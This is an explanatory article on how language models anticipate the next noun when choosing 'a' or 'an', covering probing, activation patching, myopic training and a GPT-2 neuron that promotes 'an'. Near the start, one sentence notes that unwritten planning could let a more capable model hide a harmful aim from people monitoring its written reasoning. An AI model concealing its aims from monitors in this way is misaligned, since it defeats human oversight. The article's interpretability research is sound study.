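# How language models choose "a" or "an" before a noun they have not yet written

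## Why the choice between "a" and "an" depends on a word not yet written

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token is often a whole short word and sometimes a fragment of a longer one. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. One token is added to the text, and the process repeats. This creates a small difficulty with the English indefinite article, because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word, which the model has not yet written.

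Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave language models the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" and recorded the next token. The expected answer is "an accountant". The model has to produce the article before "accountant" appears in the text, and it cannot correct the article afterward because each token it emits becomes fixed input for later steps.

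A model could produce the correct article in two ways. Its probabilities for "a" and "an" may already reflect which words are likely to follow, or it may write an article more or less by default and then continue with a word that fits. The second way also produces good English, because a prompt whose likely answer is "an accountant" can also be answered with "a bookkeeper". Correct articles in finished text are therefore weak evidence of anticipation, which means using information about words likely to come later to choose the present token. Stronger evidence is that some models write "an" when "accountant" is the likely answer, although in the Qwen-3 family of open models only the larger ones do so reliably.

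Hanna and Ameisen are interested more broadly in how models plan without writing the plan down. In a more capable model, such planning could hide a harmful aim from people who monitor its written reasoning. Article choice is an example of unwritten planning that is simple enough to analyze in detail.

### The rule and its use as a test

"An" goes before a word that starts with a vowel sound, and "a" goes before a word that starts with a consonant sound. Spelling is only a rough guide. "Hour" starts with a consonant letter but a vowel sound, so it takes "an". "University" starts with a vowel letter but the "y" sound in "yes", so it takes "a". The article before an abbreviation depends on how people say it, as in "an MP3". The article can also vary by accent, as with "herb", which takes "an" for most Americans and "a" for the British.

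The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word directly after the article, which may not be the noun. We write "a bookkeeper" but "an experienced bookkeeper". In *Shape Conditions and Phonological Context*, Asudeh and Klein (2001) reject a dictionary entry in which "an" selects a noun that begins with a vowel. They argue that the article's form depends on the first sound of whatever word immediately follows it in the phrase, regardless of that word's grammatical category. They trace the observation to the linguist Leonard Bloomfield, who in the 1930s stated the rule in terms of the next word.

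A model that is about to write "a certified accountant" is right to choose "a", even if the experimenter expected "an accountant" and marks the answer wrong. In experiments, it therefore helps to distinguish the following word from the planned word. The following word comes directly after the article, and its first sound decides the article's form. The planned word is the content word that an experiment expects the model to produce, such as "accountant". They are often the same word. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, work with the following word and call its first token the "trigger token".

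The choice between "a" and "an" is a convenient test of whether a model anticipates the next word. In the three models that Kim and Lee study in most detail, each form is a single token, so the model makes the choice in one step and two numbers are enough to measure it. The two forms also mean the same thing, so earlier text has almost no bearing on the choice except through what it implies about the next word. Earlier sentences may settle a choice between "a" and "the", because those words differ in meaning. However, "a" is much more common than "an", so a model that didn't anticipate the next word at all would still do well by always writing "a". Most of the evidence therefore comes from cases that call for "an".

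Psychologists have also used "a" and "an" to study prediction, because the choice between them depends on the word that follows. In 2005 DeLong, Urbach and Kutas had people read sentences such as "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly", followed by either "a kite" or "an airplane", and recorded a brain response that weakens as a word becomes more expected. They reported the effect at the article as well as at the noun, which suggested that readers had predicted "kite", including its opening sound. *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension*, with nine laboratories and 334 participants, reproduced the effect at the noun but not at the article. However, *Evaluating the compatibility of predictive coding as a model of linguistic predictability*, a review of reading research, points to differences in method and analysis that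 may limit the replication's reliability. The readers in these studies saw an article that someone else had chosen, whereas a language model generating text has to choose the article itself. Researchers can also inspect and alter the computation behind that choice in ways that are not possible with a human reader.

### What happens inside the model at each step

The models in these studies are transformers, neural networks built from a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer in turn then adds its output to the vector at each position in the text. Researchers call the running total the residual stream.

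A layer has two main parts, attention and the MLP, or feed-forward block. Attention copies information into a position from that position and earlier ones, so at "is" the model can use "financial records" from several words back. It can't copy from later positions because, during generation, those words don't exist yet. The MLP processes each position separately. Its hidden layer has thousands of units called neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, and the larger the activation, the more strongly the neuron pushes the residual stream in its own fixed direction.

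Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things, so much recent work looks for features instead. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that represents one recognisable thing, such as accounting. Hanna and Ameisen find features with a transcoder, an auxiliary network that reproduces an MLP's output using a few active, interpretable features.

After the last layer the model converts the residual stream at the current position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is the token's logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities: it raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum over the whole vocabulary. The sum cancels when one compares two tokens, which leaves a simple relation:

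P("an") / P("a") = e^(logit of "an" − logit of "a")

If the logit of "an" is 2 higher than that of "a", "an" is about 7.4 times as likely. Any part of the network that favours one article must do so, directly or indirectly, by changing this difference.

A rule outside the network picks the token. The rule can be greedy, always taking the most probable token, or it can sample at random in proportion to the probabilities. Suppose "a" has a probability of 55 per cent and "an" 45 per cent. A greedy run writes "a" every time, so someone who saw only the output might think "a" was the only likely choice. Sampling would give "an" in nearly half the runs. Hanna and Ameisen score the top prediction on each input. This is a sound way to measure whether the model gets the article right, but it doesn't show how close the two probabilities were.

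A model can anticipate the noun using only the words it has already read. At "is", the residual stream can contain information about accountants because the model can compute it from the earlier words "handles financial records". Experiments are needed to test whether the residual stream does contain this information and whether it affects the choice of article.

### Planning forward and backward

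Hanna and Ameisen say a model is planning only if it has an internal representation of a later token or concept and meets two conditions. Under forward planning, the representation causes the model to produce that token or concept at least two positions after the end of the input. Under backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write a context that "licenses" the later word, meaning a context the word properly fits. In the accountant sentence, a representation of "accountant" must be active by the time the model reaches "is". It must help produce "an" as the next token and cause the model to write "accountant" one token after that. Article choice is about the smallest case of planning, because the definition requires a distance of at least two tokens.

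*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two terms but defines them differently. In forward planning, the model forms representations at earlier positions that encode properties of a later goal token. In backward planning, it uses those representations to generate the tokens in between. In one of the paper's examples, the answer to a question is "elephant". The representation forms by the end of the question, and "an" is the token in between. The definitions become fully causal only for what the paper calls successful planning, in which the representation must contribute causally to the goal word and the tokens in between must make that word more likely.

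A representation of "elephant" that forms but has no influence on the noun could count as forward planning under Maar and colleagues' bare definition, but not under Hanna and Ameisen's. The stricter definition is better because a representation that has no effect explains nothing about what the model writes.

The forward condition can hold without the backward one, as Hanna and Ameisen show with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well form a representation of Austin as soon as it has read "Texas". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" later, the forward condition holds. But the word in between, "is", would follow whatever the capital was. The representation of Austin is present when the model writes "is" but very probably doesn't cause it to write that word, so there is no backward planning. The article in "an accountant" is different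 because it depends on the noun.

### Information that is present and information that the model uses

The Texas example also shows why finding a later word inside a model is not enough to establish planning. Researchers usually look for such words with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a coming word, from the model's activations. Several earlier studies recovered future words or topics with probes or related methods, and some researchers took this as a sign of planning. Hanna and Ameisen object that successful prediction is weak evidence of planning. A probe could predict many future tokens of a model that always writes the same token, or of one that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, though neither model needs a plan. Probes can also detect information that is in the activations but plays no part in the computation.

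They tested the worry on a task like those in earlier work. They gave models the opening sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduces a new animal. A probe used the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict which of the four most common animals the model would name. It did fairly well on some models, with F1 scores (a measure of classification on which 1 is perfect) of 0.6 to 0.7 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 and near 0.6 for two of the Qwen-3 models. They then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal, and replaced the first prompt's last-token activations in every layer with those from the second. If the model had been relying on the information the probe used, it should have named the second prompt's animal. Every model they tried did this in under 10 per cent of cases, and in most cases the original animal stayed.

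The result is not conclusive. The copying changed only one position, so the model could still work out its animal from the rest of the prompt, and Hanna and Ameisen accept that if a plan consisted of several features, they would need to intervene on all of them. Llama-3 also responded more than the Qwen-3 models did. But Hanna and Ameisen give another reason to doubt that the models plan in this task. One continuation introduces "a small, curious fox", and the words before "fox" would suit many animals, so the model had little to prepare in advance.

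*Where's the Plan?* (2026) makes the same distinction, using "planning-compatible representations" for what a probe can detect and "causally active planning sites" for what an intervention confirms. It reports that Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion had planning-compatible information at a line break. The models still depended on the last word before the break, so a probe at the line break would have located the plan in the wrong place.

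The remedy is to change something inside the model and watch the output. Activation patching, the method used in the animal test, copies an activation from one run into another. To test the article, one could copy activations from the run on "Someone who heals sick pets is", where the natural answer is "a veterinarian", into the run on financial records and see whether the model switches from "an" to "a". Ablation sets a neuron or feature to zero. If a feature for "accountant" supports "an", removing it should lower the probability of "an". Steering changes an activation along a chosen direction. Maar and colleagues compute such a direction as the difference between the model's average activations on questions that call for one noun, such as "heart", and on questions that call for another, such as "eye". They add 1.5 times this direction to the residual stream at a single token, then check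 whether the articles in the answers change along with the nouns.

Interventions can also mislead, because almost any large enough disturbance changes what a model writes. Hanna and Ameisen therefore repeat their interventions on randomly chosen active features to check whether the features they are studying matter more. Kim and Lee follow their decoding with a causal test. Such causal evidence deserves much more weight than a successful probe.

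It still leaves open how common such anticipation is. The description of an accountant nearly forces a single noun, but in ordinary prose many nouns are possible and an adjective may come first, so a mechanism that works on the test sentences might have little effect elsewhere. It also leaves open whether the model has already committed to a noun when it writes "an". The model may have selected "accountant" and matched the article to it, or it may still be giving weight to "accountant", "auditor" and "bookkeeper", and favor "an" because two of the three begin with a vowel.

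## What training on next-word prediction requires

A model can choose between "a" and "an" as well as the preceding text allows without settling on a noun. Training pushes its probability for "an" toward the share of cases in which "an" follows that text. That share depends on every word that could come after the article.

### "An" as the sum of its continuations

Some word always follows "an". A text can continue with "an accountant" or "an auditor" but not with both at once, so the probabilities of the possible phrases add up:

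P("an" | context) = Σ P("an *w*" | context), summed over every word *w* that can follow "an"

The same holds for "a". Dividing one sum by the other gives the odds:

P("an" | context) / P("a" | context) = total probability of "an" with a vowel-initial word / total probability of "a" with a consonant-initial word

Any model's own probabilities satisfy the first equation, because its probabilities for the words after "an" add up to 1. This is true even of a model that always gives "an" a probability of one half. The equation constrains the model when the right-hand side comes from actual text. A well-calibrated predictor, here one whose probabilities match the frequencies in text for each context, has to match that sum, but it doesn't have to choose one of the words in the sum.

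This example assumes that the word after "Someone who handles financial records is" will be an article, and that one of five nouns will directly follow it. The probabilities are invented.

| Noun | Probability | Article | Once "an" is written | Once "a" is written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accountant | .40 | an | .89 | 0 |
| auditor | .05 | an | .11 | 0 |
| bookkeeper | .30 | a | 0 | .55 |
| cashier | .15 | a | 0 | .27 |
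| treasurer | .10 | a | 0 | .18 |

The calibrated probability of "an" is .40 + .05 = .45. A greedy run therefore prints "a", which rules out "accountant", the most likely of the five nouns. The run continues with "bookkeeper", producing a phrase with a probability of .30 when "an accountant" had .40. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues object in *Thinking into the Future* that next-token generation forces a model to commit to one choice at every step. Here the model commits only to the article, and three nouns remain possible after it.

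The sum includes every word that could follow the article, including adjectives. If a quarter of the writers who meant "accountant" wrote "a certified accountant", .10 of the probability would move from "an" to "a". The correct probability of "an" would then fall to .35, even though "accountant" would still be the most likely noun.

*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) uses the same addition to explain how next-token predictors can look ahead. It starts from a score for whole sequences and derives the score each token needs for the predictor to produce those sequences with the same probabilities. A token's score is its immediate reward plus a term for the future, which is the logarithm of the sum of *e*^score over everything that can come next. If "a" and "an" have equal immediate rewards, only the future term affects the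 choice between them. In the example, that term is ln .45 = −0.80 for "an" and ln .55 = −0.60 for "a". The difference of −0.20 is the logit difference that produces odds of .45 to .55.

Every candidate contributes to a sum like this, whereas a plan for the best noun would use only the largest term. But the result describes ideal scores and doesn't show that a transformer, which must work from the context in one pass, learns to approximate them.

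### Plan, hedge and stored phrase

A model with a committed plan for the likeliest noun would give "an" a probability near 1 in this example, while a hedging model would give it .45. Training measures the difference by the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Its unit is the nat. If "an" follows in a share *p* of cases and the model gives it probability *q*, the average loss is

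−*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

and this is lowest when *q* equals *p*. With *p* at .45, the calibrated answer has an average loss of about 0.69 nats, almost the same as for a coin toss. A model that gives "an" 99 per cent has an average loss of about 2.54 nats. It loses almost nothing when "an" comes next, but 4.6 nats in the 55 per cent of cases where "a" does.

A transformer normally has no random step between the context and the probabilities. Chance enters only when the rule outside the network picks a token, so a model that plans a noun would plan the same one each time it saw the same context. It therefore could not normally match the frequencies by planning "accountant" in 40 per cent of runs and "bookkeeper" in 30. Small changes of wording might lead it to plan different nouns, but that would hardly lower the average loss, because such changes carry no information about the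 word the writer chose. If the model gave "an" a probability of 99 per cent in 45 per cent of similar contexts and gave "a" 99 per cent in the rest, the average loss would still be about 2.3 nats.

Training on text discourages fully confident plans wherever several nouns are plausible, but a model could still commit weakly to one noun. It might represent only "accountant", with no rival such as "bookkeeper", and still give "an" a probability near .45 by combining the noun's push toward "an" with a general leaning toward "a". The article's probability alone can't reveal this, so an experiment also has to examine the rival nouns.

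When one noun dominates, the two accounts make almost the same prediction. Suppose "accountant" has a probability of .98 and the other nouns all start with consonants. The calibrated model gives "an" 98 per cent and the planner gives it 99 per cent, and their average losses differ by about 0.004 nats. Prompts that nearly force a noun are therefore useful for finding anticipation but can't show which kind it is. Selecting passages from ordinary text can cause a similar problem. Kim and Lee run an experiment that predicts the word after the article from the model's state before the article, and they keep only passages where the model's top prediction is correct for both words. This filter tends to keep passages with one strong candidate.

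A third account is that the model may have stored "an accountant" as a single unit, so that writing "an" is like writing the first part of a long word. This requires neither a plan nor a comparison of nouns. In familiar cases, this account can give the same numbers as the hedge. If the stored units "an accountant" and "an auditor" have weights of .40 and .05, "an" again gets .45. The two accounts should differ on unfamiliar material, such as a noun that the model has never seen after an article, or an unusual adjective before a familiar noun.

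Hanna and Ameisen raise this objection against their own results. They answer that the larger Qwen-3 models also choose correctly between "is" and "are" in sentences like "there is 1 dog left", where a single stored unit is much less plausible. This evidence makes a general mechanism more likely, but it comes from a different construction, so very common phrases with "an" may still be stored.

The loss on the article depends only on the total probability of "an", so a model could learn something even simpler, a direct link from words like "financial records" to "an", and never represent a noun at that point. It would choose the same articles as a model that anticipates "accountant", so only experiments that alter the representation of the noun can rule this out.

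### Why top predictions undercount "an"

In the bookkeeping sentence, a calibrated model's top prediction is never "an", although "an" follows 45 times in a hundred. Ordinary text mixes such uncertain cases with easier ones. Suppose that "an" has a probability of .95 in 10 contexts out of 100, .25 in 40, and .01 in 50. "An" then occurs 20 times on average, but a perfect predictor makes it the top choice only 10 times. Recall, the share of a form's occurrences that the top prediction gets right, is 47.5 per cent for "an" and over 99 per cent for "a". This predictor makes no avoidable errors, and better information about upcoming nouns couldn't raise its score.

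The shortfall of "an" depends on which article is more probable in uncertain contexts. If "an" had a probability of .55 in most of them, top predictions would contain too many "an"s. But "a" is more common, and Kim and Lee find signs that models inherit this imbalance, so "a" will usually be more probable when the model is uncertain. A model can therefore have low recall of "an" in ordinary prose and still anticipate upcoming words well. This is a weaker explanation for low recall on Hanna and Ameisen's sentences, which they wrote to push the model toward one particular word.

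### Work done for the present and for the future

The calculations so far describe what a perfect predictor would output, but what a network learns depends on the training signal. After each prediction, training estimates how a small change in each weight would have changed the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. Because attention lets later positions use information from earlier ones, the loss on a later word can also change what the model learns to compute at an earlier position.

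*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) examines how much models use this route. It distinguishes two explanations for earlier findings that language models contain information about later words. In pre-caching, the model computes something useless for the present prediction because it will help with a later one. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that best serve the present prediction also happen to help with later ones.

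"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" tests whether a model computes some information specifically to help predict later tokens, which it calls pre-caching, or whether the information computed for the next token also happens to help later. It compares normally trained models with "myopic" ones, whose training blocks the signal from later losses to earlier positions. A myopic model can still read the past but gets no reward for preparing for later tokens. The gap between its loss and that of a normally trained model measures how much pre-caching helps.

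The first experiment used an artificial task that rewards pre-caching. The model reads a random number at each position. Usually it only has to repeat that number, but with probability *p* it has to add up a sine function of each of the ten numbers before it. A two-layer transformer has difficulty computing ten sines at once, but it can easily compute one at each position and store it for later, although this doesn't help with the current answer. Normally trained models learned to do this. On a scale where always answering zero scores 1.26, their losses were between 0.003 and 0.096, compared with 0.97 to 1.26 for myopic models. The normally trained models stored the sines even when *p* was 0.01, although about nine in ten stored values would never be needed.

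On English text, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design reached a loss of 3.28 nats with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. This gap was small, since a model that could not read earlier positions reached only 5.33. Most of the benefit of context therefore remained even when training did not reward preparation for later tokens. Wu and colleagues also trained a model to concentrate on the present token while it read the past from a frozen, normally trained model. Its loss was just 0.02 nats lower than the normal model's, so preparing for later tokens reduced the normal model's accuracy on the present token very little. In the Pythia family, the gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size, up to 2.8 billion parameters. Those runs started from normally trained weights, so they don't show how large the gap would be after myopic training from the beginning. All these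 models are small by present standards, and the figures don't transfer to current ones.

Article choice mainly fits the "breadcrumbs" explanation, in which the information a model computes to predict the next token also helps it predict later ones. When the next words are "an accountant", information about accountants helps the model predict "an" and then helps it predict "accountant" one step later. The loss on the article is therefore enough to train the model to compute that information. This also holds for a myopic model, which is trained to compute only what helps with the next token, so a small performance gap between myopic and ordinary models on English text is not evidence against the anticipation of nouns.

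Some of the work may still be pre-caching. If the model already identifies the occupation at "records", this does little to help predict the next token, since "is" would follow for most occupations. Identifying the occupation helps later, when the model uses the result at the next position.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) describes another source of such early information, called circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that training develops because it helps at one position can also appear at others where it has no immediate use. An "accountant" feature might be active at "records" just because the network learned it for use at other positions.

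They also repeated the myopic comparison with tiny models trained on children's stories. The gap was much larger, 3.29 nats against 2.53, but probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from both kinds of model. Pre-caching clearly helped with these stories, but the models could learn simple syntax without it, and choosing an article seems to require something closer to simple syntax than to the structure of a story.

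In a further test on Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, Rofin and colleagues compared the effect of each of many features on later predictions with its effect on the next one. They then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead. Features that mostly served later predictions contributed less to these maps than features that served the next token, which they regard as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. A probe for future words may therefore pick up mostly information that the model is using now. That fits article choice, although the test was a correlation across features and did not look specifically at articles.

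### The article that training supplies

Another reason to doubt that next-token training produces good planners is teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token during training from the true text before it. Suppose the text reads "is an accountant" and the model gives most of its probability to "a". It incurs a loss on "an", but it then predicts the next token from the correct "an", so it never has to continue from its own mistake.

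In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue that this can stop a model from learning to look ahead. They accept that a next-token predictor can in principle represent any distribution over texts, but they question whether training finds the right predictor.

Bachmann and Nagarajan's test uses a graph with several paths leading out from one central point. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections, the starting point and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write out the path to the goal. Only the first step is difficult, because choosing the right path requires looking ahead to the goal. At each later step, the model only has to find the connection that leads on from the previous point, which the training text supplies. The researchers call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading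 its trainer's cues. Once the model has learned the shortcut, the later steps teach it nothing about finding the goal, and the first step alone is too weak a signal to teach it that.

The models Bachmann and Nagarajan tried, including GPT-2 Large and one with the non-transformer Mamba design, fitted the training examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they did no better than picking a path at random, succeeding about one time in five when there were five paths. Given a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, wherever it led. Training on the reversed path solved the problem. Hiding the correct answer from the model's input during training also worked, but only on some of the easier graphs.

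Later work supports the diagnosis, but its limits are still unclear. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) notes that a model of this type can represent a solution, but leaves open whether teacher forcing can teach it one. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) uses a tree-shaped task without the shortcut. On that task, models trained on next-token prediction began to learn planning, though models trained to predict several future tokens at once still did better.

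In the bookkeeping example, when the text reads "an accountant", a calibrated model loses 0.80 nats on "an" and 0.12 on "accountant". A model that ignores the upcoming noun and gives "an" its overall frequency, say one in five, loses 1.61 nats on "an". But because "an" rules out "bookkeeper" and "cashier", this model can also lose just 0.12 nats on the noun. Failing to anticipate the noun therefore increases the loss only on the article.

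That penalty also varies with context. Compared with always giving "an" a probability of 0.2, calibrated predictions lower the average loss by 0.16 nats in the bookkeeping sentence. The reduction is 1.48 nats when the true probability of "an" is 0.98, but only 0.15 when the true probability of "a" is 0.98, because the fixed prediction already favors "a". Most of the pressure to anticipate the noun therefore comes from contexts where the next word almost certainly starts with a vowel sound.

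Even so, articles are much easier to learn than the first step on these graphs. On the graphs, the model has to get a whole chain of steps right before its guess improves at all, whereas any rough information about the next word makes the article a little more predictable. The model also learns which occupations go with financial records from many other sentences, including ones with "the accountant" or "accountants", so it still learns something useful from the noun's own loss. Mistakes also do less harm. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) warns that an early error can lead to more errors when a model has to continue from its own output. After a mistaken "a", the model can still write "bookkeeper" instead of "accountant", its most likely noun. Teacher forcing weakens the pressure to anticipate the noun, but the loss on the article still applies that pressure directly.

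### Rewards after pretraining

These arguments concern training on existing text. Developers usually go on to train a model with rewards for whole responses, which changes the probabilities it should learn. Blondel and colleagues show that in the usual formulation, the ideal model multiplies each response's earlier probability by *e*^reward and rescales the results to sum to 1. The article's probability is still a sum, now calculated from the new weights. If the reward multiplies the weight of "an accountant" by four, the probability of "an" rises from .45 to .75 without the model committing to one noun.

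Training may not reach this ideal in practice. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) report in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers damages calibration, so calibrated hedging describes such models less reliably than models trained only on text. Maar and colleagues found that on neutrally worded questions, steering toward a chosen answer worked better in instruction-tuned models than in base models, and they suggest that instruction tuning boosts planning. But if instruction tuning concentrates probability on fewer answers, a model that only hedges would also choose its article more confidently, so a confident choice is not enough to show that the model planned the noun.

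## A single neuron in GPT-2 Large that promotes "an"

In 2023 Joseph Miller and Clement Neo asked how GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, chooses between "a" and "an". On one prompt, they traced much of the choice to a single neuron. The project began at a 48-hour hackathon, where their entry was titled *We Discovered An Neuron*. One of the judges, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, wrote that he hadn't seen anyone seriously apply activation patching to individual neurons before and was surprised that it worked.

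### Finding the neuron

Miller and Neo had trouble finding any prompt for which GPT-2 Small's top prediction was "an", so they switched to GPT-2 Large. They suspect that smaller models predict "a" instead because it is more common. GPT-2 Large has 774 million parameters and 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35.

The prompt that finally worked was "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear ...". GPT-2 Large gave "an" a 64 per cent probability of coming next. Without the first sentence, the model gave a higher probability to other continuations, such as "up". Replacing "apple" with "lemon" produced a second, "corrupted" prompt, for which the model predicted "a".

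This prompt is easier than the sentence about financial records because the model can copy the noun instead of working it out from a description. The word "apple" is already in the prompt, and the pear sentence shows the pattern to follow. The prompt therefore tests whether the model can match an article to a noun that the text makes easy to predict.

Miller and Neo used the logit lens to find where the preference for "an" arises. This technique converts the residual stream partway through the network into logits, as if there were no further layers. They plotted the logit of "an" minus the logit of "a" after each layer. For most of the network "a" had the higher logit, and then the difference jumped toward "an" after the MLP in layer 31. They guess that the earlier layers mostly predict that an indefinite article comes next, and that "a" is more likely to be correct until the model has taken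 the noun into account.

The logit lens only shows when the preference becomes visible, so they turned to activation patching. They patched activations from the original prompt into the corrupted run, one component at a time, and measured how far the model moved back toward "an". If *D* is the logit of "an" minus the logit of "a", the score is

recovery = (*D* patched − *D* corrupted) / (*D* original − *D* corrupted)

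A score of 1 means that the patch restored the whole difference, 0 means that it did nothing, and a negative score means that it moved the model further toward "a". A score of one half doesn't settle which article wins. Suppose *D* is 2 on the original prompt and −1 on the corrupted one. A patch that recovers half the gap brings *D* to 0.5, and "an" is ahead. If the two values are 1 and −2, the same recovery gives −0.5, and "a" is still ahead. (These numbers are invented.)

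Among the attention layers, layer 26 mattered at the word "picked". Miller and Neo reasonably take this to be where information about "apple" arrives, but the patch shows only that something that differs between the apple and lemon prompts arrives there. It could be the noun itself or just the fact that the next word starts with a vowel sound.

The MLPs in layers 0 and 31 stood out. Layer 0 probably has little to do with articles. Nanda guesses that the first MLP in GPT-2 extends the step that turns tokens into vectors, so it matters wherever the two prompts contain different words. Patching the MLP in layer 31 recovered 49 per cent of the difference.

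Miller and Neo then patched the neurons of layer 31 one at a time. This is possible because an MLP has only one hidden layer, so its neurons don't feed into one another. Patching neuron 892 alone recovered 50 per cent, slightly more than patching the whole layer. The layer's more than 5,000 other neurons therefore contributed nothing on balance, although some may have cancelled each other out.

In the logit lens, layer 31 appeared responsible for nearly all of the shift to "an", but patching it recovered only half of the difference. The other half is unexplained. A reply to a commenter who asked about this mismatch suggested an explanation that nobody has tested. On the lemon prompt, the MLP in layer 33 may add to the logit of "a", and a patch in layer 31 would hardly change that.

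Nanda found the patching convincing and the rest of the hackathon evidence weaker. He objected to an experiment labelled ablation in which clementneo had flipped the sign of the neuron's activation instead of setting it to zero. GPT-2's neurons never have strongly negative activations, so flipping the sign puts the model in a state it doesn't normally enter, and a drop in "an" predictions could be a side effect. The judges ranked the entry first for reproducibility but eleventh for generality.

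### Congruence, and other neurons with a token of their own

Patching showed that the neuron moves the model from "a" toward "an", but it could do so in several ways. It could raise the logit of "an", lower the logit of "a", or set off other neurons in later layers. To find out, Miller and Neo examined its output weights, the fixed direction in which it pushes the residual stream. They took the dot product of these weights with the vector that represents a token, and called the result congruence:

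congruence(neuron, token) = output weights · token vector

Neuron 892 promotes "an" directly. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to embed input tokens and to compute output logits, so the neuron's activation multiplied by its congruence with "an" is roughly what it adds directly to the "an" logit, ignoring a final rescaling step and anything later layers do in response. Its congruence with "an" is far higher than with tokens such as "any" and "had". Its other high scores are for "An" and for versions of the same letters without a leading space. No other neuron in the model has as high a congruence with "an", though a few come fairly near.

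One commenter asked why Miller and Neo hadn't used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. They replied that length matters because if two neurons' output weights point the same way but one neuron's are a hundred times larger, that neuron has a hundred times the effect on the logit. The commenter answered that the length of the output weights is partly arbitrary, since a network could double a neuron's input weights, halve its output weights and behave exactly as before. Miller and Neo accepted this and suggested scaling congruence by the size of the input weights.

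Training usually penalizes large weights, and for a fixed overall effect the penalty is lowest when a neuron's input and output weight vectors are equally long, which makes their lengths less arbitrary. Doubling the input weights and halving the output weights also leaves a neuron's effect unchanged only with a simple activation function such as ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, so this rescaling only approximately preserves the effect. Congruence is best understood as the effect per unit of activation, so a neuron with modest congruence can still matter more than one with higher congruence if it is more active. The patching result doesn't depend on how the weights are scaled or how congruence is interpreted, because patching measures the combined effect of activation and weights.

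Miller and Neo also used congruence to search for similar neurons without writing a prompt for each word. They looked for tokens whose most congruent neuron scored well above the second most congruent. One result was neuron 1921 in layer 28, which matched "though". Its activation was a poor guide to whether the model would predict "though", because the neuron also promotes "however". When "however" was the top prediction, the neuron had succeeded, but the count recorded a failure.

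They then required that the token be the neuron's best match and the neuron be the token's. The best-scoring pair was neuron 4142 in layer 33 with the token "i". For the top five pairs, the token became the top prediction much more often as the neuron's activation rose. One of the five tokens was "an" without a leading space, a fragment that mostly occurs inside longer words, and its neuron is not neuron 892. The weights could still be misleading, because a handful of strange tokens scored very high with many neurons at once. Miller and Neo tentatively attributed this to a known quirk of high-dimensional spaces in which a few points lie close to almost all the others.

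### Whether the model underpredicts "an"

A single prompt can't show what a neuron does in general, so Miller and Neo ran GPT-2 Large on about 10 million tokens from the Pile, a large and varied public collection of text. They grouped the positions by the activation of neuron 892 and counted how often "an" was the top prediction in each group. The share rose with activation, and above about 10, "an" was almost always the top prediction. The curve was noisy, which suggests that other parts of the model also promote "an", or that the scores of competing tokens sometimes rise with it. The result is a correlation, but it makes it unlikely that the neuron matters only for apples and lemons.

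In the same text, "an" occurred 12,000 times but was the model's top prediction only 1,500 times. Miller and Neo conclude that the model systematically underpredicts it. Even if all 1,500 predictions were correct, recall would be 12.5 per cent.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a calibrated model also has low recall of "an" when the next token is uncertain in many contexts. Such a model would produce these counts if it gave "an" a probability of 0.8 at 1,500 positions, 0.1 at another 108,000 where some other token was more likely, and zero everywhere else.

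This test is also much harder than a choice between two articles, because at each of the 10 million positions "an" has to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary. In most places where a writer used "an", the text could also have continued with "the", a preposition or a verb, just as "picked" could have continued with "up". Much of the shortfall may come from uncertainty about whether an article comes next, which is unrelated to vowels.

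A fairer test would add up the probabilities the model gave "an" across the whole text and compare the total with 12,000. A total well below that would show real underprediction. Another test would look only at places where one of the two articles follows and check whether "an" appears there as often as its probability relative to "a" implies. The count of 1,500 is poor evidence for Miller and Neo's suspicion, but the suspicion may still be right. Kim and Lee find in three newer models that made-up words resembling vowel-initial ones draw a weaker preference for "an" than consonant-like ones draw for "a", and they attribute this to how common the two forms are.

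### What activates the neuron

Neuron 892 promotes "an", but its output weights don't represent the noun that follows, such as "apple". If the model anticipates the noun, it must represent it elsewhere, and that representation must influence the neuron through its input weights. This input side of the mechanism matters most for whether the model plans ahead, and Miller and Neo barely examined it.

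In a reply to a commenter, they reported measuring how closely the residual stream matched the neuron's input weights at each layer. The match began to grow only around layer 16, and no single layer was responsible for most of it, which is partly why they didn't investigate further. This result and the importance of attention in layer 26 can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Patching isolates what differs between the apple and lemon prompts, whereas the match with the input weights also includes anything the two prompts share, such as the expectation of an article.

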